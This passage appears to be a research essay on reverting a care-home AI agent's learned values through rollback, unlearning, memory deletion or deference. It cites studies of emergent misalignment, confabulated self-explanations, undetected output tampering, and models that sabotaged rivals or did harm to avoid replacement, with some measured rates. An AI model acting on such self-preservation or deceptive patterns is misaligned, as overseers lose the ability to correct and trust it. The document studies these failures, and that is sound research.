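A full rollback restores an agent's memory files as well as its weights. If an operator restores only the weights, information removed from them can return from memory, which *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls "backflow". The term also covers the reverse case, where a model regenerates information deleted from memory and writes it down again. The paper's method cleans the memory first and then retrains the model. It also traces which summaries came from the deleted records, so that it can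 remove those with no other support and keep the rest. A full rollback doesn't need this tracing because it returns the whole memory store to an earlier date.

Testing the model alone can give the wrong impression of what the agent has forgotten. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, used three methods to make small models forget facts about fictitious authors, and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. On the facts it was meant to forget, one method gave Qwen3-8B the lowest score of the three when the model worked alone (16.8%), but the highest when it also had a memory and a search tool (36.9%).

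Lin and colleagues say that memory can restore lost answers. But they also say the memory store contained no record of the forgotten authors, so the higher score may partly come from guesses that happened to use more of the right words. Either way, an operator should test the whole agent.

If the agent keeps learning in its weights, the operator would also need to restore the optimizer state, which includes running averages of recent training adjustments. According to *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026), this state can carry an influence that has no visible effect on the model until later training on unrelated material. If the operator restored the old weights but resumed training from the current optimizer state, part of the value shift could return.

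### How many new cases it takes

In the worked example, the 40 cases multiplied the odds on *H*, the hypothesis that overriding wishes does serious harm, by 16. If all the cases count equally, every ten of them double the odds. An agent therefore stops overriding wishes at the first new case *n* for which

(starting odds) × 2^(*n*/10) > (odds at which overriding stops paying)

The rolled-back agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 and stops overriding when they pass 1 to 2. After 10 new cases the odds are exactly 1 to 2 and the agent is indifferent, so it stops overriding after the 11th. Residents therefore go through 11 more incidents before the agent relearns what it had learned before the rollback.

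| Agent | Starting odds on *H* | Odds it must pass | Switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | 1/4 | 1/2 | 11th new case |
| Selective reversion, prior lowered to 1/65 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 11th new case |
| Selective reversion, weight on harm cut to 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 4th new case |
| Selective reversion, only the conclusion reset | 1/4, or 4 after rereading the logs | 1/2 | 11th new case, or on rereading |
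| Selective reversion, cases made uninformative | 1/4 | 1/2 | Never |

The agent with the lowered prior remembers all 40 cases, but it needs as many new ones as an agent that remembers none, because the operator chose its prior to exactly offset the evidence in the logs. Keeping the evidence preserves the agent's knowledge of the residents but doesn't spare them any of the new cases.

The agent with less concern for harm switches soonest, but only because the operator lowered its weight on harm to 1.2, the smallest cut that worked comfortably. At 1.1, it would switch at the 14th case. At 1 or less, it would never switch, because even near-certain harm would not outweigh the gain in punctuality.

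These counts assume that the cases are independent and equally strong, that the agent reads new cases as it read the old ones, and that uneventful mornings don't count against *H*. They also assume that the agent reconsiders its ranking after every case. The original agent evidently didn't, because it changed its ranking after the 40th case, when by these counts it should have changed it at the 11th. It must have reviewed its logs only after some months. A rolled-back agent with the same habit could go through another 40 cases before changing its ranking again.

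Whether the rollback causes these incidents depends on whether *H* is true. If frail residents fall just as often under any schedule, most of the new falls would have happened anyway. Before the rollback, the agent thought *H* was 80% likely.

Although the agent forgets, the operator can keep a copy of the logs elsewhere, so a person can check the schedule after the first new injury and step in long before the 11th. But the operator then has to learn what the agent had already learned.

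### Why forgotten grounds seem harmless

People often keep a belief after forgetting their evidence for it, and most of us don't think this makes them unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes two main explanations. One is that memory is a reliable process, so it can justify a belief even after the original evidence is gone. The other is that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it, unless there is reason to doubt it.

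A third explanation, like Harman's coherence theory, lets people keep a belief unless they have special reasons to give it up. McGrath's *Memory and epistemic conservatism* (2007) defends this view with an example. Suppose you falsely believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. You heard it from your six-year-old son and should have doubted it, but you have long since forgotten where you heard it. McGrath thinks it is still rational for you to keep the belief, because nothing you now know distinguishes it from your other beliefs about history, so dropping only that one would be arbitrary.

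The philosopher Tyler Burge holds the rival view that memory preserves whatever justification a belief had when the person formed it. A belief formed without good reason therefore remains irrational until the person gains a new reason for it.

Both views can be extended from beliefs to values, though neither philosopher was considering an AI's ranking. On both views, an agent whose memories are deleted in the injury version may keep putting wishes first, because it reached that ranking on good evidence. The views differ on the flattery version, where the ranking resembles the Hannibal belief. If McGrath is right, an agent that has forgotten the family's messages can rationally keep the value those messages produced. This is bad for the operator, because deleting the memories destroyed the evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

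Full rollback also makes an agent forget, but the agent forgets reasons against its ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia article calls the human equivalent "forgotten defeat", in which someone forgets a reason for doubt and goes on believing. On McGrath's view, the rolled-back agent is as reasonable as the person who is wrong about Hannibal. The rollback is objectionable because of what happens to the residents.

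### Grounds that are still there

None of this helps the selectively reverted agent in the injury version, because it hasn't forgotten anything. McGrath has to deal with a similar case. If merely holding a belief makes it rational to keep, then someone who jumps to a conclusion seems to become rational as soon as he believes it. McGrath replies that holding a belief doesn't make it rational to keep when the person could use ordinary reasoning to construct a reason against it from what they already have in mind.

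A gambler who believes that red is due, and remembers why he thinks so, has everything he needs to see his mistake. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom that his other beliefs contradicted, but finding the contradiction took Bertrand Russell's brilliance, so Frege was rational to accept the axiom until Russell showed him the contradiction.

The reverted agent is in the same position as the gambler. After reading 40 reports of distress and injury, it can easily come to doubt the practice that preceded them, and it can no longer appeal to the principle that protects people who have forgotten the grounds for their views.

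Memory deletion has its own weakness, depending on how the agent uses its records. Unlike a person, an agent that works everything out afresh from its files can't keep a conclusion without the evidence for it. With the cases gone, it would return to its release-day prior and its old ranking. It would keep the new ranking only if it treated its present 80% confidence in *H* as settled, without checking where the figure came from.

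### Memories that other records imply

Even after the reports are deleted, the model may be able to deduce the information in them from other facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model made to forget who Camila Flores's child is. If it still knows who her husband is, and that he is Wyatt Ross's father, it can work out the answer. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, using invented families and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. When used to remove a single fact, the methods either left enough information to deduce it or also removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

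In the care home, the agent could reconstruct many of the falls from ambulance bookings, physiotherapy referrals and its own old schedules, so the operator would also have to decide which of those records to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, automate a similar choice for facts stored in a model's weights. Their program searches for chains of facts that lead to the target fact, then selects facts to remove so that every chain is broken with the least loss. It counts a fact as a smaller loss if the model's confidence in it is lower. They report deeper forgetting than from removing only the target, and less damage than from removing every supporting fact.

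Even the set of records whose removal loses the least can contain something useful. For example, the agent might be unsure about a physiotherapy referral that the resident badly needs it to remember. A full rollback avoids the search for this set, but it loses every later record, useful or not.

### Subtracting the influence of chosen training data

Some methods fall between restoring one value and restoring everything. For an agent that has learned in its weights, one candidate comes from researchers at the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use the checkpoints, or saved copies of a model's weights, that developers routinely store during training. The method has three steps:

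1. Take a checkpoint *θ*₀ from before the model met the unwanted data.
2. Train it briefly on that data alone, which gives new weights *θ*₁.
3. Subtract the difference from the current weights *θ*.

The corrected weights are

*θ*′ = *θ* − *α* · (*θ*₁ − *θ*₀)

where *α* sets how much to subtract. A developer can also add back a similar difference calculated from data the model should retain. Simply returning to *θ*₀ would be a full rollback, and Rezaei and colleagues reject it because the model would lose everything else it had learned since.

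The method did best at removing false information. Training on false statements about well-known people and things cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting the influence of those statements raised it to 64.0%.

Results with fictitious authors were more mixed. After one model had supposedly forgotten 20 of 200 authors, 84% of its answers about those 20 were no longer closest to the true answer. But only 42% were closest to the answers of a model that had never read about them. Its score on the remaining authors also fell from 94% to 82%.

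According to *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, an article from TRAILS, an institute the team's leader belongs to, the method still works with checkpoints from very early in training. That was true for the false statements, but with the fictitious authors, the model scored only 64% on what it should have remembered when the earliest checkpoint was used.

### Does this remove the memory, the value or both?

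Suppose training on the 40 cases changed the care-home agent's weights, and the operator subtracts the influence of those cases. This should remove both the agent's knowledge of the falls and its response to them, since it learned both from the reports. The result would be a rollback limited to 40 experiences.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for results like this. They define it as producing a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the chosen data. If those data gave the model a general ability, such as skill at mathematics, the model must lose that ability too, unless it would have gained it from other data. A method that keeps the ability is editing or suppression, even if it is useful. By this standard, neither selective reversion nor memory deletion counts as unlearning, because each keeps part of what the model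 learned from the cases.

To subtract only the value, the operator would need training examples that show the value without the facts, such as invented cases of an agent in another home granting requests. It is not known whether the subtraction would then leave the agent's knowledge of the falls intact, because Rezaei and colleagues' main tests covered facts and memorised text, not values.

One result suggests that an operator who can recognise a value in a model's internal activity may not know what to subtract from its weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one direction from the model's activity throughout training completely prevented emergent misalignment. Keeping the same direction out of the changes to the weights made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7%. The two set-ups differed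 in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

The value can also survive if other experiences support it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that researchers often confuse. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, while "unlearning" removes the whole behaviour they illustrate, including what the model learned about it from other examples.

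In the care-home example, if the operator untrains ten of the 40 cases, the odds on *H* fall from 4 to 2 and the agent still puts wishes first. The operator would have to untrain 31 before the agent went back to overriding them. Even untraining all 40 might not be enough if the agent had also learned from residents' complaints.

Subtraction may also leave more of the new ranking behind than a rollback does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models tend to recover supposedly forgotten content when trained further on harmless material. A checkpoint from before the cases never contained the new ranking, so later training can't revive it in this way, provided the operator also restores the training state.

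None of these methods changes a text log, so an agent that can still open the 40 reports after the subtraction could use them to reach the new ranking again.

### Is it still the same agent?

Some philosophers, following John Locke, think a person survives through memory. On that view, the selectively reverted agent is the same agent that worked in the home before the intervention, and the rolled-back agent isn't, because it remembers none of those months. Memory deletion is an intermediate case, since the agent loses 40 of its thousands of memories.

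If survival depends on what someone cares about, memory deletion preserves the agent best. Selective reversion interrupts the agent's survival, though perhaps only slightly, because one ranking is a small part of what it values. The interruption is greater if the operator has also reduced the agent's concern about harm, because the agent then also differs from how it was on release day.

On neither view does the later agent survive a full rollback, though both can count it as the return of the earlier one. That may matter little if the agent has no interests of its own, but residents and staff would still notice the change. Someone who had spent weeks explaining why she needs her visit early would have to start again because the agent wouldn't remember agreeing to it.

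## Can the agent be given a reason to accept the restored values?

An operator who keeps the agent's memories could also explain to the agent why they restored its old values. If the agent accepted the explanation, it would hold the old ranking of values for a reason and would be less likely to go back to the new one.

### Reasons that leave the memories in place

An agent can accept an undercutting reason and still keep every log entry. The operator might show that the agent's cases were unrepresentative, perhaps because it logged falls that followed an overridden wish but few other falls. The operator might instead show that somebody made up the reports, or that pressure distorted the agent's judgement and led it to read more into the logs than they support.

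Such a reason has to be fairly strong. In the worked example, the agent gives *H*, the hypothesis that overriding wishes does serious harm, a probability of 0.8 if the 40 cases are good evidence and 0.2 if they are worthless. If *u* is its probability that they are worthless, then

*P*(*H*) = 0.2*u* + 0.8(1 − *u*)

The agent overrides wishes only when *P*(*H*) is below 1/3, so *u* has to be above 7/9, or about 0.78. A vague remark that the logs may be unreliable wouldn't be enough.

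In the flattery version, the operator can give the agent a true undercutting reason. All the messages came from one family, who praised the agent for giving way whether or not this was good for anyone. Once the agent understands this, the standards it had at release give it grounds to drop the new ranking while keeping the messages. It would also drop its belief that overriding wishes is wrong, which might have survived if the operator had only restored the old line.

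Telling an agent that its judgement was distorted is more complicated than telling it that a report was false. Philosophers call evidence of distorted judgement a "higher-order defeater", because it concerns the agent's reasoning and not the subject it was reasoning about. The flattery isn't evidence about how often residents fall, so it is hard to say how a Bayesian agent that learns of it should adjust its probability for *H*. One suggestion is that people should treat their own reasoning like any other instrument, such as a thermometer that reads too high in the sun. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this approach can't coherently handle cases where someone is rationally unsure what rationality requires. The flattered agent has the easier task of working out whether the messages changed its ranking, and the operator can help by showing it how a copy that never read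 the messages ranks the same requests.

### When the evidence is good

In the injury version, if the 40 reports are accurate and typical, no undercutting reason exists. The operator has to either invent one, appeal to authority, or leave the conflict unresolved.

An invented reason could work for a while. If the operator says that a nurse fabricated the reports and the agent believes it, the old ranking fits the agent's beliefs again. But the agent may then fail to warn new staff about moving visits, and it may discount that nurse's next report. It could also learn from ambulance bookings that the falls happened, which would give it grounds to doubt anything else the operator told it, including a true explanation about flattery.

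Sometimes the operator has another kind of honest reason. For example, late medicines may have harmed residents in ways the agent never logged. That harm wouldn't undercut the 40 cases, but it could outweigh them. An operator who can show this doesn't need to revert the agent's values, because the agent would change its ranking after seeing the evidence.

### Deference without agreement

An operator without such evidence can still ask the agent to defer. The agent would go on believing the old ranking is wrong, but would follow it because nobody can yet verify the agent's judgement.

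The main argument for this is that the agent's confidence proves little. An agent that was flattered into its new ranking can be as sure of it, and defend it as skillfully, as one that changed after seeing 40 injuries. An operator who can't tell the two apart may reasonably want both to follow instructions. OpenAI takes a similar position in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section under which the model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag any disagreement with people's decisions. OpenAI also warns there against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

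This argument supports deference only until somebody has checked the agent's judgement. In the injury version, a manager could do much of that checking by reading 40 reports in an afternoon, and an operator who never reads them has little excuse for calling the agent's view unverified. The right to set the schedule doesn't give the operator any special knowledge of what happens to frail residents when their visits are rescheduled. Most people would probably think a nurse who kept following a protocol through 40 injuries had deferred for too long.

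Deference also has to be selective, because a resident's family can claim authority as easily as a manager can. *Selective Rigidity*, by Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu, tested whether agents could resist pressure, including false claims of authority, while accepting legitimate corrections. It proved that a filter that looks only at an agent's current behaviour can't score much above 0.25 on the paper's combined measure. The paper's own filter, which also tracks how the agent has changed over time, scored 0.260, with a confidence interval of 0.212 to 0.306. Random guessing scored 0.239, so the filter may be no better than guessing. The agents were fairly simple, built on two Qwen2.5 models, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a care home that relies on deference should give its instructions through a channel that families can't write to.

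Even where deference is right, it changes the agent's conduct without reverting its values. The agent still thinks *H* is 80% likely and still ranks wishes first. It will start granting wishes the same day the operator withdraws the instruction, and it may already grant them where the instruction doesn't apply, such as when it plans an outing. To find out whether an agent is deferring or has reverted, the operator could ask how it would schedule visits if it could choose.

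Deference may be enough for an operator who only wants medicines to arrive on time. It's also easier to reconcile with the logs, because the agent can truthfully say that overriding residents' wishes hurts them and that it overrides those wishes because the home has told it to.

### People who keep a belief after its basis has gone

Even a true explanation may not change the agent's mind. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told them they had done well or badly, then explained that the scores were random and decided in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, yet the false scores still affected how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in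 future. In the second experiment, observers watched the test and the explanation, and their impressions of the participants persisted too.

A fuller explanation worked better. Ross and colleagues report that participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves when the experimenters also discussed how impressions can outlast their evidence. They suggest that people's biased explanations may sustain such impressions. For instance, a student who hears that she did badly may remember times when she misjudged a friend's mood, and still have those memories after learning that the score was false.

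The flattered agent could do something similar. If it has decided that residents' dignity requires granting every wish, it can still make that argument after learning that the praise meant nothing. So the operator should explain both that the flattery happened and how it worked. It might help to show the agent that it began writing about dignity only after the family's messages, and that it logged their thanks but not the visits that ran late elsewhere.

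Harman feared that calling people irrational for keeping a belief after a debriefing would imply that most ordinary beliefs are irrational too. In *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, the philosopher David Godden avoids this implication by pointing out that a debriefing actively discredits the belief's grounds. But his argument seems to work only while the belief has no other support. The student who remembers misjudging her friends has some further evidence, even if the false score made her look for it. An agent that now appeals to dignity may also have a real argument, which the operator would have to answer.

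The operator can also place the explanation next to the family's messages, so the agent always reads them together. That may not be enough, since Dabas and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore irrelevant memories removed only part of their effect.

### What a corrected model knows about itself

When an operator corrects a model by fine-tuning, the model has no record of the change unless somebody writes one. It may still describe its present behaviour fairly well. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They made the models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, then corrected the models with right answers or secure code.

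At each stage, the researchers scored the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts, asked the models what they would prefer to do in various situations, and had them rate themselves on traits such as harmfulness and honesty. All scores run from 0 to 1, and they averaged 0.07 before any fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the three sizes.

| Training subject | Measure | After bad examples | After correction |
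|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmful answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Harmful intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and mostly stopped doing so after the correction. But in the trivia models, self-ratings recovered much more than conduct did. Most of this gap came from the smaller models, since the full-sized trivia model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The conduct score also counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so it isn't strictly comparable with the self-ratings. Still, a care-home agent might say it puts the schedule first while continuing to grant most requests.

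Vaugrante and colleagues asked the models what they were like, not whether anyone had changed them. They also concede that the models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful without examining their own behaviour.

Training may make self-reports more accurate. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed from the prompt. The training labels described the model's earlier behaviour, but its behaviour shifted somewhat during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its current behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This worked only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to its original behaviour.

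An agent with this training might correctly predict whether removing the 40 cases would change its schedule. Guo and colleagues also found that explanations still matched a model's behaviour after other training changed it, but they didn't test a model with memories that opposed the change.

### Would the agent invent grounds?

Suppose the operator restores the old ranking without telling the agent. When a manager asks why the schedule comes first, the agent finds the rule in its own file alongside 40 reports of harm. It might say that it doesn't know, or it might decide that old age had caused the falls and write that down, which would affect how it read the next case.

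People readily invent reasons for choices they did not make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

Wu also told 15 language models, without any pressure, that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the record contained a model's choice but not its reasoning, four models became significantly more likely to accept it. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

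If values work the same way, deleting the agent's old verdicts makes a relapse less likely but also makes it easier for the agent to mistake the restored ranking for its own conclusion.

Models also rarely recognise that someone has tampered with their output. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swapped a word in the output of 19 models. The models remarked on something odd in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but recognised that someone had substituted a word in fewer than 0.1% overall. Some attributed the change to a typo or a playful choice of their own. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that when models were altered internally without being told, they defended the resulting false belief, sometimes by supposing that the user had made a mistake.

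Putting a reason for the restored values on record may help the agent accept them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that models gave explanations that fit whichever option they had happened to pick. When researchers put a choice and a reason for it in the context beforehand, the models later gave that reason.

These experiments involved single words, isolated beliefs and choices between two answers. An agent might be more likely to notice a change to a value it had followed for months, but nobody seems to have tested this.

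### Teaching values with reasons

An operator who retrains the agent could include reasons in the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on good conduct alone. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined a chance to pursue its goal unethically, such as by sabotaging a rival system. Misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

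In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the reasons for preferences before giving them examples. In one experiment, they trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained it by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical statements of the preference. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

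The care-home operator faces the same ambiguity. A set of polite refusals fits the idea that medicines must arrive on time, but also the idea that residents' wishes don't matter. The operator would want the agent to learn only the first.

Li and colleagues also tested situations in which an agent could do harm to avoid being replaced. Training on documents that taught the reasons, and then on examples, cut the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. When the models were trained on examples with written-out reasoning but not the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%. But with enough of these examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.

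Explanations also made models less likely to misuse a rule to justify harmful conduct. One model did this 20% of the time after learning the rules alone, 12% after learning more detailed rules, and 2% after learning the reasons for the rules.

These results mainly concern how far good conduct spreads to new situations, not how long it lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived further reinforcement learning, but the later training also targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction. Neither team gave a model memories containing strong evidence against what it had learned.

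In the injury version, teaching reasons could backfire. If the agent is taught to put punctuality first because punctual rounds keep residents safe, it will find evidence against that reason in the logs. An agent that has learned to act on reasons might then drop the old ranking sooner than one that had only learned a habit. A true explanation about staff hours or late medicines wouldn't have this weakness.

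OpenAI has also moved towards teaching values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, so that models can use good judgement where instructions run out while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these values and will share results later. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the revision shows what the company is aiming for but isn't evidence that values taught this way last.

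### Telling the agent and letting it object

The simplest way to disclose the edit is a dated note in AGENTS.md that gives the old line, the new line, who changed it and why. In the flattery version, the note would explain how the family's messages had affected the agent. In the injury version, it might say that the home puts the round first because of staff hours and late medicines, and that nobody disputes the 40 cases. The agent may still disagree, but it can answer truthfully when a nurse asks about the rule. Disclosure could also help an agent trying to undo the edit, although a capable agent might discover the edit from its logs anyway.

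The operator could also leave the agent's raw memories unaltered and label each stored verdict with when and how the agent reached it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. This bias largely disappeared when researchers told the model that another model had given the answer.

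Telling the care-home agent that somebody else wrote its verdicts would be false, but a true label such as "written before the reversion, after hundreds of messages from one family" may have some of the same effect. In the injury version, the label should include the fact that the verdict is based on 40 accurate reports, so that the agent doesn't discount them.

Finally, the operator could let the agent object through a channel that a particular manager has to read. Kutasov and colleagues got their best training answers from a model told to argue openly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. They measured misconduct, but not how often the trained model objected.

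The agent's objections would also help show whether an explanation had worked. In the flattery version, the agent should stop objecting once it understands what the family's messages did. In the injury version, it should keep objecting, and citing each new fall, until the manager either shows that late medicines do more harm than the falls or changes the ranking.
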